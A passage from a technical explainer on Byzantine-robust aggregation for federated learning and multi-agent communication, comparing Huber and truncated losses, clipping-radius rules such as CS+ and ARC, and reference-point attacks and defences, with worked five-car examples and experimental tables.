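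Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the Huber loss continuing to increase with an outlier's distance. This is slightly misleading, because outliers at (−20,0) and (−200,0) give the same estimate when the threshold is fixed. The error arises because an outlier pulls on the estimate with strength τ however far away it is.

Their alternative replaces the Huber loss with the truncated quadratic. Each step sums the deviations of the messages within the radius, ignores the other messages, and divides by n. In an example with ten honest points around (0,0) and nine false ones around (10,10), the Huber iterations moved away from the honest mean even when they started there. The truncated-quadratic iterations converged to the honest mean, including when they started at the mean of all 19 points. They can do so from a distant start because the theorem requires a larger radius there. For the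 five cars, the radius at the origin would be 8.2, enough to include every honest message but not (−20,0).

The worst-case guarantees for the truncated quadratic and Huber losses have the same factor. The reasons to prefer the new rule are therefore its behaviour against distant outliers and, mainly, its experimental results. The table gives percentage accuracy on handwritten digits with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine. Half of the data was sorted by digit, so the clients' data differed considerably. The Gaussian-kernel rule uses a Welsch-type loss.

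| Attack | Huber | Gaussian kernel | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian attack | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| "A little is enough" | 95.9 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| False labels | 97.2 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| Copies of an honest client | 96.5 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Bit flipping | 9.8 | 13.1 | 95.8 |
| Inner-product manipulation, enlarged | 32.3 | 76.6 | 96.3 |

The truncated quadratic was slightly worse than Huber against the first four attacks and far better against the last two. This fits the five-car example, in which ignoring distant messages does not help against an attacker who stays close. The gap against "a little is enough" grew to almost three percentage points with seven Byzantine clients. The Gaussian-kernel rule also failed against bit flipping, even though it gives distant messages almost no weight. Wang and colleagues say its results were weaker because the kernel's width is hard to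 choose.

The last attack in the table was a modified form of inner-product manipulation. This attack normally sends a vector a tenth as long as the honest mean, but Wang and colleagues made it nine times as long as the mean in this experiment to test large outliers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 25 clients, Huber's accuracy against this attack rose from 11.3% with two attackers to 35.8% with three and 42.2% with four, although their theory predicts that it should fall as attackers are added. However, the false vectors also became shorter, from 34.5 times the honest mean with two attackers to about 16 times with four. The length of a distant vector should not affect a Huber estimate with a fixed threshold once the algorithm has converged. Each rule ran for only ten iterations, so part of Huber's failure may be due to the threshold, the starting point or the small number of iterations.

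### M-estimators inside graph neural networks

A graph neural network processes data whose items are linked, such as scientific papers that cite each other. Each node repeatedly updates its vector by combining it with its neighbours' vectors, much as a receiving agent combines messages. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared several networks designed to withstand attacks and found that the three most robust performed similarly. They explain this by showing that all three, despite their seemingly unrelated designs, approximately minimise a sum of absolute differences between neighbours.

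According to Hou and colleagues, this also explains why all three fail under stronger attacks. Each false neighbour adds a pull that does not disappear with distance, and the pulls accumulate as the attacker adds more links. In a simulation with honest points around (0,0) and outliers around (8,8), the absolute-distance estimate moved further from the true mean as the share of outliers grew. Hou and colleagues did not test the Huber loss, but it has the same constant pull beyond its threshold.

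Their remedy is another redescending loss, the minimax concave penalty. For a distance r, it equals r − r²/(2γ) up to a threshold γ and stays at γ/2 beyond it. It is close to the plain distance when r is near zero, and neighbours further away than γ get no weight. The total loss also includes a term that keeps each node close to its initial vector. Each layer of the network performs one reweighting step, and Hou and colleagues prove that no step raises the total loss.

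One test isolates the effect of the loss by comparing two versions of the graph network that are otherwise identical. The task was to classify papers in Cora ML, a citation network. The attacker knew the graph network it was attacking and could change a target paper's links, up to a set percentage of their original number. Without an attack, both versions classified 84.0% of the targets correctly. When the attacker could change as many links as the paper originally had, accuracy was 53.3% with the absolute distance and 70.7% with the new loss. When it could change twice as many, accuracy was 14.0% with the absolute distance and 69.3% with the new loss. An ordinary, undefended graph network scored 82.7% without an attack, 2.7% at the first limit and 0% at the second.

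The attackers also adapted to the new loss by choosing links to nodes with similar vectors, since more distant ones had no effect. Their attack changes which vectors reach a node but not what those vectors contain. A receiving agent faces a different attack, in which a compromised teammate can choose its vector freely and so would find it easier to stay just inside the threshold.

A simple classifier that ignored the links and used only each paper's own features was correct for 72.6% of the targets at every attack strength. It did better than the best robust network once the attacker could change as many links as the target paper had. A receiving agent could likewise ignore its messages if it suspected a strong attack, provided it had a policy trained to act without them. This would have a drawback, since runs of the CommNet junction task failed far more often without messages.

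## How the clipping radius is set

Norm clipping, centered clipping and the Huber estimate all depend on the clipping radius τ. The example has mostly used the convenient value τ = 1.5, but other values can give much worse results. Suppose the honest messages are again (4,1), (4,−1), (5,0) and (3,0), the attacker sends (−20,0), and the receiver makes one pass of centered clipping from (3.5,0). The second coordinate of the aggregate is then 0 for every τ.

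| Radius | First coordinate of the aggregate | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.58 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| 2.24 | 3.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| No clipping | −0.80 | 4.80 |

With a very small radius, the clipping pass shortens every honest deviation to almost nothing, so the aggregate keeps the reference point's error. Any radius between 1.12 and 1.5 gives 3.60. Above 1.5, no honest message is clipped, so a larger radius benefits only the attacker. The attacker sends one of the five messages, so each additional unit of radius moves the aggregate another 0.2 towards the attacker.

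### A fixed radius from clean runs

The simplest way to set the radius τ is to measure honest messages before deployment. The designer records runs without attackers, computes each message's distance from the reference point the receiver would use, and sets τ to the largest distance or to a high percentile. In the example, the largest honest distance is 1.5. No sender can change this radius later, and the designer doesn't have to guess how many teammates might be compromised.

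Choosing the percentile is harder for messages than for gradients. A radius at the 95th percentile shortens one in twenty honest messages, and these may include the rare warnings that make communication worthwhile. Clean recordings also do not show how much an attacker can do within the radius. Sun and colleagues had to test with an attacker to find that a radius of 3 largely stopped their backdoor and a radius of 5 did not.

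With learned messages, the designer can also choose τ first and train the senders to stay within it. Clipping gives a sender no signal about the length of its message, so the designer would have to add a penalty for messages beyond the radius. This isn't possible in federated learning, where the data and the model determine the length of an honest gradient.

A fixed clipping radius does not satisfy Gaucher and colleagues' condition on clipped sums or the other definitions of robustness, so most alternatives compute the radius from the messages.

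### Balancing lost information against the attacker

He et al. derive a radius by bounding two errors and minimising the sum of the bounds. Let w_i be the weight of sender i, b the total weight of the compromised senders, and S the sum over honest senders of w_i · ‖m_i − v‖².

1. Clipping shortens an honest message at distance r > τ by r − τ, which is never more than r²/τ. The honest messages together therefore lose at most S/τ.
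2. Each compromised message contributes a deviation of length at most τ, so all of them together contribute at most bτ.
3. The sum of the squares, S²/τ² + b²τ², is smallest when the two terms are equal.

This gives

τ = √(S/b).

The radius is zero if every honest message equals the reference point. It grows without limit as b approaches zero, so with no attackers the rule becomes the plain mean. In the example, with weights of 1, S is 1.25 + 1.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 5 and b is 1, so τ is about 2.24.

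In the example, this "ideal" radius does worse than a radius of 1.5, giving 3.45 instead of 3.60. It minimises a bound on the error, and the bound is loose here because it allows for clipping to change the sum of the honest deviations by up to 2.24. No honest deviation is longer than 1.5, so clipping at a radius of 2.24 doesn't shorten any of them.

The main difficulty is that S includes only honest senders, and the receiver does not know who they are. He and colleagues therefore propose a percentile rule for practical use. The receiver sorts the messages by distance, keeps the closest ones up to a total weight of 1 − δ, where δ is the largest share of weight that compromised senders could have, and computes

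τ = √(sum over the closest senders of w_i · ‖m_i − v‖²).

With weights of 1/5 and δ = 1/5, the four closest messages are the honest ones. The radius is √(5/5) = 1 and the aggregate is (3.58, 0).

The practical formula does not divide by b. He and colleagues describe the resulting radius as generally a bit smaller than the theoretical one. If the closest senders are all honest, it is √δ times the theoretical radius, which is 0.45 times when one sender in five is compromised and 0.32 times when one in ten is. Gaucher and colleagues put the division back in the version they tested, which again gives a radius of 2.24 in the example.

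In gossip averaging, the rule must also count the receiver's own weight. Suppose a receiver gives a weight of 1/6 to itself and to each of five neighbours, and δ is 1/6. The limit is then 5/6. If the receiver leaves out its own weight, all five neighbours fit within the limit, including the compromised one, which can then make the radius arbitrarily large.

### Ranking the distances

Gaucher and colleagues choose the radius τ by rank in CS+, the practical rule with q = 2 mentioned earlier. When every message has weight 1 and at most b senders are compromised, τ is the 2b-th largest distance from the reference point. For the five cars, the distances are 23.5, 1.5, 1.12, 1.12 and 0.5. With b = 1, τ is the second largest, 1.5, and the aggregate is (3.60, 0). For unequal weights, τ is the largest value for which the messages at distance τ or more have a total weight of at least 2b.

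A smaller constant q means that the guarantee covers more attackers. The ideal radius of He and colleagues requires knowing who is honest, yet it has q = 4 and a limit of one attacker in nine members in a fully connected team, compared with one in five for CS+. A receiver with the same knowledge could achieve q = 1 by using the b-th largest honest distance. In the example, this distance is again 1.5. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether any rule without that knowledge can achieve q = 1.

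They also tested CS+ against the percentile rule, in the version that divides by b. Two fully connected groups of 13 honest workers, with links between the groups, learned to classify handwritten digits. Each worker had between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours. The attackers searched for the most damaging length of false vector separately for each honest worker, so they could take the current radius into account. An attack that pushed the two groups apart disrupted the percentile rule more than earlier attacks had, while CS+ was highly resilient. This favours CS+, but they ran each setting only once, and the percentile rule had a larger radius than its inventors' formula gives.

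ARC, short for Adaptive Robust Clipping, is a similar rule that Allouah and colleagues developed for a central server. It measures lengths from the origin and works in three steps:

1. Sort the n vectors by length.
2. Compute k' = 2 · (f/n) · (n − f), rounded down, where f is the largest number of attackers the rule should tolerate.
3. Shorten the k' longest vectors to the length of the next one in the ranking.

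With five messages and f = 1, k' is 1. The lengths are 20, 5, 4.12, 4.12 and 3, so the limit is 5 and the mean of the clipped messages is (2.2,0), as with norm clipping at radius 5. If the receiver applies ARC to distances from (3.5,0) instead, the limit is 1.5, the same as with CS+. ARC and CS+ choose the same rank whenever 2f² is at most n. With more attackers, ARC's limit is a little higher. For example, with ten messages and f = 3, ARC uses the fifth largest length and CS+ the sixth.

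ARC is meant to be applied before a robust rule. If that rule has constant κ in Allouah and colleagues' definition of robustness, described earlier, adding ARC raises κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f). This at most triples κ, because no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). The plain mean has no finite κ, so this bound does not cover a receiver that only averages after ARC. Such a receiver also still has norm clipping's problem with a common offset.

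In the digit experiment where a fixed radius of 2 failed against false labels, Allouah and colleagues found that ARC improved the results under both attacks. Across three image datasets, it helped most when there were many attackers and the workers' data differed greatly. Part of their explanation applies only to training. ARC never lets a false gradient be longer than the longest honest one, which limits the damage as long as the model starts from a point where honest gradients are small. With a bad starting point, the guarantee no longer includes this advantage. A team with finished networks has no starting model, so only the limit on the length of a false message carries over.

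### Removing messages before clipping

In Yang and Ghaderi's (2024) remove-then-clip method, each worker first discards the neighbours' vectors that fail a filter, then clips the rest around its own vector. A simple version discards the most distant vector. In the example, this removes (−20,0), and a radius of 1.5 leaves the others unchanged, so the aggregate is exactly (4,0).

Removal works well against a careless attacker, but one that knows the rule can stay just inside the range of honest messages and make the receiver discard one of them instead. If the attacker sends (2.01,0), which is 1.49 from the reference point, the receiver discards the honest (5,0). The remaining four messages average (3.25,0), an error of 0.75. A receiver that clips at 1.5 without removing anything has an error of 0.4.

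The guarantees of Gaucher and colleagues differ in a similar way. A rule that discards the b longest differences and adds the rest has q = 4, while CS+, which clips, has q = 2. These guarantees cover only the worst case, so they do not rank the two methods against every attack.

### A typical distance as the scale

In robust statistics, a common way to set a Huber threshold is to estimate the scale of the data and multiply it by a constant:

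τ = c · median of the distances ‖m_i − v‖.

The median distance in the example is 1.12, and with c = 1 the aggregate is (3.60, 0). For single numbers from a normal distribution, the textbook value of c is about 2, which would make the radius 2.23 and the first coordinate of the aggregate 3.45. That value does not suit vectors in general, because the typical length of a deviation depends on the number of coordinates. A designer can instead choose c from clean recordings. The receiver does not need to know how many teammates are compromised, as long as they are a minority.

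A receiver can also carry the radius over from one time step to the next and correct it gradually. Andrew and colleagues (2021) developed a rule of this kind for private federated learning, where the server must not see the length of any one client's update. The rule is

new τ = τ · exp(−η · (p − γ)),

where p is the fraction of messages within the current radius, γ is the desired fraction and η is a step size. If too few messages fit, the radius grows, and if too many fit, it shrinks. With γ = 0.5 it settles around the median distance. The original adds noise to p for privacy, but a receiver that sees every message can compute p exactly.

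Zhao and colleagues fix their Huber threshold in advance, but their error bound shows that a suitable value depends on how much data each client has. More data per client reduces the part of the error caused by attackers only if the threshold shrinks too. A server that knows how many samples each client has can calculate how close honest gradients should be to each other, but a receiver of teammates' messages has to measure their spread.

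### How far compromised senders can move the radius

Each rule that uses the current messages also gives attackers some control over the radius. The table shows the radius each rule gives for the distances from (3.5,0). The last column gives the radii that one compromised sender can produce by changing only its own message.

| Rule | What the designer or receiver must know | Radius | First coordinate | Possible radii |
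|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, largest clean distance | Clean recordings | 1.50 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| Ideal radius of He and colleagues | Who is honest | 2.24 | 3.45 | 2.24 |
| Percentile rule of He and colleagues | Largest compromised share | 1.00 | 3.58 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| Percentile rule as tested by Gaucher and colleagues | Largest compromised number | 2.24 | 3.45 | 1.66 to 2.24 |
| CS+ | Largest compromised number | 1.50 | 3.60 | 1.12 to 1.50 |
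| ARC applied to distances | Largest compromised number | 1.50 | 3.60 | 1.12 to 1.50 |
| Median distance, c = 1 | That most senders are honest | 1.12 | 3.60 | 1.12 |
| Quantile tracking, γ = 0.5 | That most senders are honest | About 1.12 | 3.60 | About 1.12 |

The ranges are narrow because an attacker can only change its own place in the ranking. Under CS+, b attackers can raise the radius to at most the b-th largest honest distance by sending distant messages, or lower it to the 2b-th largest by sending messages close to the reference point. Under the percentile rule, they cannot raise the radius above the value it would have with only the honest messages, because a compromised message enters the calculation only if it is closer than an honest one. The median does not move here only because two of the honest distances are equal. In general, one attacker among five can move it between the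 second and third smallest honest distances.

The attacker can reduce the CS+ radius to 1.12 only if the compromised car sends a message near the reference point, which weakens the attack. If the car sends the reference point itself, (3.5,0), it no longer pulls the aggregate to the left. The aggregate is then (3.82,0), which is closer to the honest mean than under the original attack.

Small teams are more vulnerable. In the three-agent hunting game described earlier, a receiver hears one honest and one compromised teammate. With b = 1, CS+ sets the radius to the smaller of the two distances. The attacker can send the reference point, which makes the radius zero, so the honest teammate's message has no effect. This attack works whenever there are fewer than 2b honest senders, so it also works if two of five messages are compromised and b is 2.

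Underestimating the number of attackers is even worse. Suppose a second compromised car joins the original five and also sends (−20,0), but the receiver still uses b = 1. The second largest distance is now 23.5, so CS+ clips nothing and the aggregate is the plain mean, (−4,0). With larger values of b, CS+ has some margin, since the radius stays at or below the largest honest distance until there are 2b attackers. The percentile rule has no margin, because one attacker more than it allows for can make the radius arbitrarily large. With the median, attackers can't do this until half of the senders are compromised.

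Overestimating b is less dangerous but still loses information. With b = 2 and five messages, CS+ sets the clipping radius to the fourth largest distance, so it may shorten as many as three messages even if all five senders are honest.

### When the scale of the messages changes

The scale of learned messages is partly arbitrary. If training multiplies every message by ten and divides the receiver's weights for the aggregate by ten, the team behaves exactly as before, but a fixed radius becomes ten times too small. In the example, the honest mean becomes (40,0) and the reference point (35,0), and one pass with τ = 1.5 gives (34.97,0), so the messages have almost no effect. If training divides the messages by ten instead, the honest mean is (0.4,0) and the attacker can move the aggregate to (0.09,0).

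Rules based on ranks, medians and sums of squares avoid this problem because their radius scales in proportion to the distances. With a fixed radius, the designer can either measure it after training, when the networks no longer change, or keep adjusting it during training.

Karimireddy and colleagues make such an adjustment when they change how workers average their gradients. One common form of momentum sums past gradients, giving older ones less weight, without dividing by the total weight. With β = 0.9, these sums are ten times as long as the running averages described earlier, so a radius of 100 for the sums corresponds to 10 for the averages. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β for this reason, and also say that τ should scale with the variance of the updates. In their proof, the radius scales with the typical distance between honest vectors, which is a square root of a variance.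 That distance shrinks by a factor of only three or four as β rises from 0 to 0.9, so the experiments reduced the radius more than the proof would suggest.

The scale of messages can also change between situations, long after training. Suppose the reference point is the previous aggregate, (4,0). The four honest cars notice an obstacle and send (−6,0), while the attacker sends (1000,0). With a fixed radius of 1.5, the aggregate moves left by 0.9 per time step, so the receiver brakes only at the fifth step. CS+ instead sets the radius to the second largest distance, 10, and one pass gives (−2,0), so the receiver brakes at once. The larger radius also lets the attacker shift the average by 2 instead of 0.3, but the honest majority shifts it further in the opposite direction.

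Quantile tracking reacts more slowly. With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the radius can grow by at most 10.5% per time step, so it needs about 23 steps to increase tenfold. If all five cars are honest and switch from (4,0) to (−6,0), the receiver brakes at the fourth time step with a tracked radius that starts at 1.12, and at the third with a fixed radius of 1.5. This slowness is harmless in federated training, where update lengths usually change over many rounds, but it is a disadvantage for an agent.

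### When only one teammate has something to report

When most messages agree closely, adaptive rules set a small radius and heavily clip any large deviation, even if it is true. Suppose three teammates see nothing and send (0,0), a fourth honestly reports an obstacle with (−5,0), and the reference point is (0,0). CS+ with b = 1 uses the second largest distance, which is zero. ARC, the percentile rule and the median distance also give a radius of zero, so all four rules remove the warning. A fixed radius of 1.5 keeps part of it and gives an average of (−0.375,0), compared with (−1.25,0) for the plain mean.

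The definitions of robustness require this, because the fourth message could just as well be false. Trained networks will rarely send exactly equal messages, but the same effect occurs, though more weakly, when messages are close together, as CommNet's many near-zero messages were.

A designer can set a lower limit for the adaptive radius, based on measurements from clean runs. The warning then always has some effect, but so does a false warning, and the rule loses its formal guarantee. An upper limit would help when there are more attackers than b allows for, because the receiver would then fall back on a large fixed radius instead of the plain mean.

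### Does the exact value matter?

Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that the clipping radius hardly matters. They trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum, using radii of 0.1, 10 and 1000 and one, three or five clipping passes, and the final accuracy was stable across all combinations. Lie He and colleagues found much the same when training without a server. They joined two groups of five honest workers, added one Byzantine worker to each group, and tried radii from 0.1 to 10 against three attacks. The results were similar for all fixed radii, and the percentile rule also did well in every case.

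Such a test may reveal little, as the result for a radius of 1000 shows. A radius that large probably shortens few gradients or none, which makes the rule close to plain averaging. Three of the four attacks in the experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues use vectors of ordinary length, so even plain averaging limits what a minority can do in one round. Accuracy can also be stable without being high, as shown by the harm that the "a little is enough" attack did without momentum.

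*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) argues that centered clipping is less secure than its good results against older attacks suggest. Those attacks build the false vector around the current honest mean, while the server clips around the previous aggregate. An attacker who starts from the previous aggregate can use the whole radius without being clipped, so a larger radius permits a stronger attack. Tests that use only the older attacks may therefore understate how much the choice of radius matters.

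Measurements by Özfatura and colleagues also raise doubts about very small radii. They trained on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data under an attack of this kind and measured the cosine of the angle between the average honest update and the reference point. It was between 0 and 0.3 at a radius of 0.1, and between −0.03 and 0.07 at a radius of 1. When the cosine is near zero, the two vectors are almost at right angles, so the distance between them is at least about the length of the honest update. A radius that is small compared with the honest updates therefore clips nearly all of them.

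When honest senders differ greatly, a small radius can cause a large error even without an attacker. Suppose three teammates send (4,0), a fourth sends (−8,0), and the reference point is their mean, (1,0). With τ = 0.1, clipping shortens all four deviations, three of 3 and one of −9, to length 0.1, and the aggregate moves to (1.05,0). If the teammates keep sending the same messages, further passes move it until it settles at about (3.97,0), close to the majority. With τ = 9, it stays at (1,0). This problem would largely go unnoticed in an experiment where all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

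The radius clearly mattered in the backdoor experiment of Sun and colleagues. Their result does not directly contradict those for centered clipping, because they clipped updates by their distance from the origin and so had no reference point near the honest updates to make up for a poor radius.

The radius also matters more when an agent's decision is close. In the five-car example, the receiver goes when the first coordinate of the aggregate is positive, and after one pass from (3.5,0) any radius below 19.5 leads to the right action. Suppose the first coordinate of the reference point and of every honest message is reduced by 3.5, so that the reference point is (0,0) and the honest mean is (0.5,0), while the attacker still sends a message far to the left. The receiver should still go, but it does so only if the radius is between 0.56 and 2. It brakes at the ideal radius of 2.24, and also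 at 0.1. A designer who tests several radii should therefore include situations where a small change in the aggregate changes the action, because average return over ordinary runs may hardly depend on τ.

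## Attacks aimed at the reference point

Centered clipping works best against an attacker who builds the false message around the honest mean. If the reference point is some distance from that mean, the attacker uses up part of the clipping radius covering that distance. Özfatura and colleagues call this the target-reference mismatch, and an attacker can avoid it by building the message around the reference point instead.

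### How much of a push survives clipping

Suppose the receiver makes one pass with τ = 1.5 from the reference point (1,0), while the honest mean is (4,0). A compromised teammate wants to push the aggregate in the second coordinate. If it adds a push of 1.5 to the honest mean, it sends (4,1.5). This message deviates from the reference point by (3,1.5), which has length 3.35. Clipping shortens the deviation to (1.34,0.67), which leaves less than half of the push. The first coordinate of the clipped deviation moves the aggregate towards the honest mean, which helps the receiver.

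If the teammate adds the same push to the reference point, it sends (1,1.5). The deviation is (0,1.5), which is exactly as long as the radius, so clipping doesn't shorten it. With the honest messages (4,1), (4,−1), (5,0) and (3,0), the first attack gives an aggregate of (2.44,0.13) and the second gives (2.17,0.3). The second attack pushes the aggregate more than twice as far sideways and also leaves it further short of the honest mean.

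An attacker could get almost the same push by sending (4,1000), since the gap of 3 is negligible next to 1000. The mismatch therefore weakens only attacks that stay close to the honest messages. The subtle attacks described earlier stay close because they must get past rules that discard outliers. An attack built around the reference point gets the full push with a short message.

Clipping also treats two deviations of the same length alike, even if one points towards the honest mean and the other away from it, so the attacker can choose whichever direction does the most harm.

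### The relocated orthogonal perturbation

Özfatura and colleagues turned these two observations into an attack called the relocated orthogonal perturbation. In its default form, each attacker constructs its message in three steps:

1. Choose a target point on the line between the honest mean and the reference point, nine tenths of the way to the reference point.
2. Take the vector with a 1 in every coordinate and subtract the part that lies along the target. The remainder is at right angles to the target.
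3. Scale the remainder to length 1 and add it to the reference point.

In the example, the target is (1.3,0), the remainder of (1,1) is (0,1), and the attacker sends (1,1).

A push at a right angle to the honest mean meets less resistance than a push directly against it, and it can build up over many rounds if it always points the same way. The direct push does more harm per unit of length, but a minority can rarely reverse an average with short messages. If five of 25 clients send the honest mean multiplied by −0.2, the plain average is still 0.76 times the honest mean, so training continues in the right direction, but more slowly.

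Özfatura and colleagues tested how much the older "a little is enough" attack depends on a steady direction. Its pushes in consecutive rounds were almost parallel, with a cosine between 0.94 and 0.999. When they reversed the push in every second round, the attack no longer prevented normal training with the trimmed mean. Momentum, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed as a remedy for subtle attacks, makes the reference point change more slowly. The new attack's right-angled push then changes more slowly too, which helps the attack build up.

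A rule that rejected vectors pointing away from the reference point would remove honest clients before attackers. At a radius of 0.1, the cosine between the false vectors and the reference point was between 0.75 and 0.94, while for the average honest update it was at most 0.3.

In federated learning, the attacker can easily find the reference point. The server sends its new model to every client, and dividing the change in the model by the learning rate gives the previous aggregate.

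### Results with five malicious clients out of 25

The main experiments used 25 clients, five of them malicious, and a single clipping pass per round. The table gives the trained model's percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, when the data was divided evenly among the clients. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and β is the momentum setting.

| Data | Radius | Attack | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
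|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Relocated | 20.3 | 39.8 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | "A little is enough" | 40.7 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | Inner-product manipulation | 64.9 | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Relocated | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | "A little is enough" | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Inner-product manipulation | 68.3 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | Relocated | 1.0 | 23.2 | 33.4 |
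| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | "A little is enough" | 11.8 | 47.5 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | Inner-product manipulation | 10.1 | 46.6 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | Relocated | 6.4 | 10.7 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | "A little is enough" | 16.3 | 45.9 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | Inner-product manipulation | 32.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 |

The relocated attack did the most damage in every setting. With a radius of 1 and β = 0.99, momentum almost completely protected the CIFAR-10 model against the two older attacks, but accuracy under the relocated attack was only 48.9%.

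A smaller clipping radius raised accuracy under the relocated attack in all the settings with β = 0.99 but lowered it in both settings without momentum. A small radius shortens honest updates as well as false ones. Once clipping has cut all of them to the same length, reducing the radius further does not change the attackers' share of the total.

To separate the effect of relocation from that of the steady sideways push, Özfatura and colleagues kept the push the same and changed only the point to which the attackers added it. On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, accuracy under centered clipping was 63.6% when they added it to the honest mean, 57.8% when they added it halfway between the honest mean and the reference point, and 46.2% when they added it to the reference point. With β = 0.99, the figures were 59.3%, 54.4% and 49.3%. Relocation therefore matters, but the attack is already strong without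 it. At β = 0.99, the attack also reduced accuracy to 65.9% with the trimmed mean and 52.6% with the geometric median, although neither rule uses the previous aggregate.

The attackers hardly needed to know the honest updates. In one variant, they used only the previous aggregate, both as the target and as the point to which they added the push. Accuracy was 40.1% with β = 0.9 and 57.0% with β = 0.99. A compromised teammate that knows the receiver's reference point could use this attack without reading the other teammates' current messages.

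Without momentum, one malicious client among 25 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 60% or less, while no other attack brought it below 84%. With momentum (β = 0.99), one attacker made little difference, but three reduced accuracy to 65.9% at a radius of 1. The attack was more effective on uneven data, where five attackers reduced accuracy to 26.4% with the same β and radius, compared with 60.8% under "a little is enough".

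These figures overstate how much an attack can build up in a receiving agent. At a radius of 1, five attackers among 25 can add a push of up to 0.2 to each aggregate. With the initial learning rate of 0.1, 1,000 such pushes in one direction would move a model in training by 20 if nothing opposed them. A receiving agent's finished networks do not change, so the pushes can build up only in what it carries over from one aggregation to the next, such as the reference point.

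### How far a carried-over reference can drift

Suppose the four honest messages stay fixed around (4,0), and the receiver starts from (4,0) with τ = 1.5 and uses each aggregate as the next reference point. A fifth sender, the attacker, sends the current reference point plus (0,1.5) on each pass. The first pass moves the aggregate sideways by 1.5/5 = 0.3. On the second pass, the honest messages reduce that error to a fifth, 0.06, and the attacker adds another 0.3, for a total of 0.36. The third pass gives 0.372. The error approaches but never exceeds 0.375, the limit kτ/(n − k) derived for the Huber estimate.

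The drift stays bounded because each honest message pulls the reference point back more strongly as the reference point moves away. This holds only while the honest messages are within the clipping radius. Here they are all at most 1.375 from the reference point, so clipping leaves them unchanged. An error of 0.375 is harmless when the honest mean is (4,0) and the receiver's decision depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive. It would reverse the decision if the honest mean were (0.3,0) and the attacker pushed to the left.

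### How an attacker can hold the reference back

An attacker can do more damage when the honest messages move. Suppose they have moved so far that all n − k of them lie beyond the radius in the same direction. Each then pulls the reference point forward with a deviation of length τ, while each of the k compromised messages can pull it back just as strongly. The reference point advances by

(n − 2k) · τ/n

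per time step. With one attacker among five and τ = 1.5, this is 0.9. With two attackers it is only 0.3, and if half of the senders are compromised, the reference point does not move at all.

Under this attack, the lag settles at no more than 0.6 if the honest mean moves by at most 0.9 per time step, but keeps growing if it moves faster. Suppose the four honest cars send identical messages, which move by 1.4 per time step. If the fifth car is also honest, the aggregate keeps up exactly, because every deviation is shorter than the clipping radius of 1.5. If the fifth car is compromised and always pulls backwards, the aggregate is 0.58 behind after the first step and falls another 0.5 behind with each further step, so it is about 10 behind after 20 steps.

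A single jump causes a temporary lag. In the earlier example, where the honest cars switched from (4,0) to (−6,0), the opposing attacker delayed braking until the fifth time step. Preparing for the jump would gain the attacker little, because even if it had first pushed the reference point to (4.375,0), five steps of 0.9 would bring the aggregate to (−0.125,0) and the receiver would still brake at the fifth step.

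Repeating the pass until it converges prevents this, because the Huber estimate usually does not depend on the starting point. But repeating it also removes the limit on how far the receiver's aggregate can move in one time step. Özfatura and colleagues used a single pass in their main experiments, so their results do not show how much repeating it would help against the relocated attack.

### Sequential clipping with a changing reference

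Özfatura and colleagues propose a different defence, sequential centered clipping, which changes the reference point while the server is combining the updates. Applied to a receiver's messages, it has four steps:

1. Sort the messages by the cosine of their angle to the reference point and divide them into clusters of similar messages.
2. Form groups by drawing one message at random from each cluster.
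3. Average the messages in the first group and shorten the distance between this average and the reference point to at most τ. The result is the new reference point.
4. Repeat the third step with each remaining group. The last result is the aggregate.

With 25 clients and groups of up to three, the server updates the reference point nine times per round, so attackers who aim at the old reference point no longer know which point the server will clip their vectors around. The sorting also helps to spread these vectors across groups. The relocated attack produces vectors with unusually similar angles to the reference point, so they tend to fall into the same cluster, and each group takes only one message from a cluster.

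On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, the rule came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, for both even and uneven data. A variant with "double clipping" matched that accuracy against the relocated attack at every momentum setting, but did no better than ordinary centered clipping against the other attacks. The basic rule needs only one clipping operation per group, so its computation grows with the number of clients much as before. However, the receiver must wait for all the messages before sorting them, and a team of five has very few groups.

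The tests did not include an attack designed against sequential clipping. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is weaker when attackers fall into several clusters, because one group can then contain more than one attacker. An attacker who knows the sorting rule could cause this by giving its messages different angles.

Grouping also gives a single attacker more influence if the receiver clips only the group averages. Suppose five honest cars all send (4,0), a sixth sends (−20,0), the reference point is (4,0) and τ = 1.5. The receiver forms three groups of two. The attacker's group averages (−8,0), so it moves the reference point by the full 1.5, to (2.5,0). If another group follows, its average of (4,0) moves the reference point back to (4,0). If the attacker's group comes last, which happens in a third of cases when the order is random, the receiver acts on (2.5,0). Ordinary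 centered clipping always gives (3.75,0) in this example, an error of 0.25. Clipping each message before averaging the group would reduce the worst error from 1.5 to 0.75, which is still three times as large.

However, sequential clipping follows sudden changes faster. If the five honest cars jump to a distant point and the sixth pulls the other way, the two honest groups each move the reference point forward by 1.5 and the third group moves it back by 1.5. The net advance is 1.5, compared with 1 under ordinary centered clipping.

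### Randomising or hiding the reference

A receiver could also keep the ordinary clipping pass and choose its reference point at random after the messages have arrived. An attacker who knew the whole rule still could not predict that point. Özfatura and colleagues argue for hiding and randomising the reference point, but they tested this only as part of sequential clipping.

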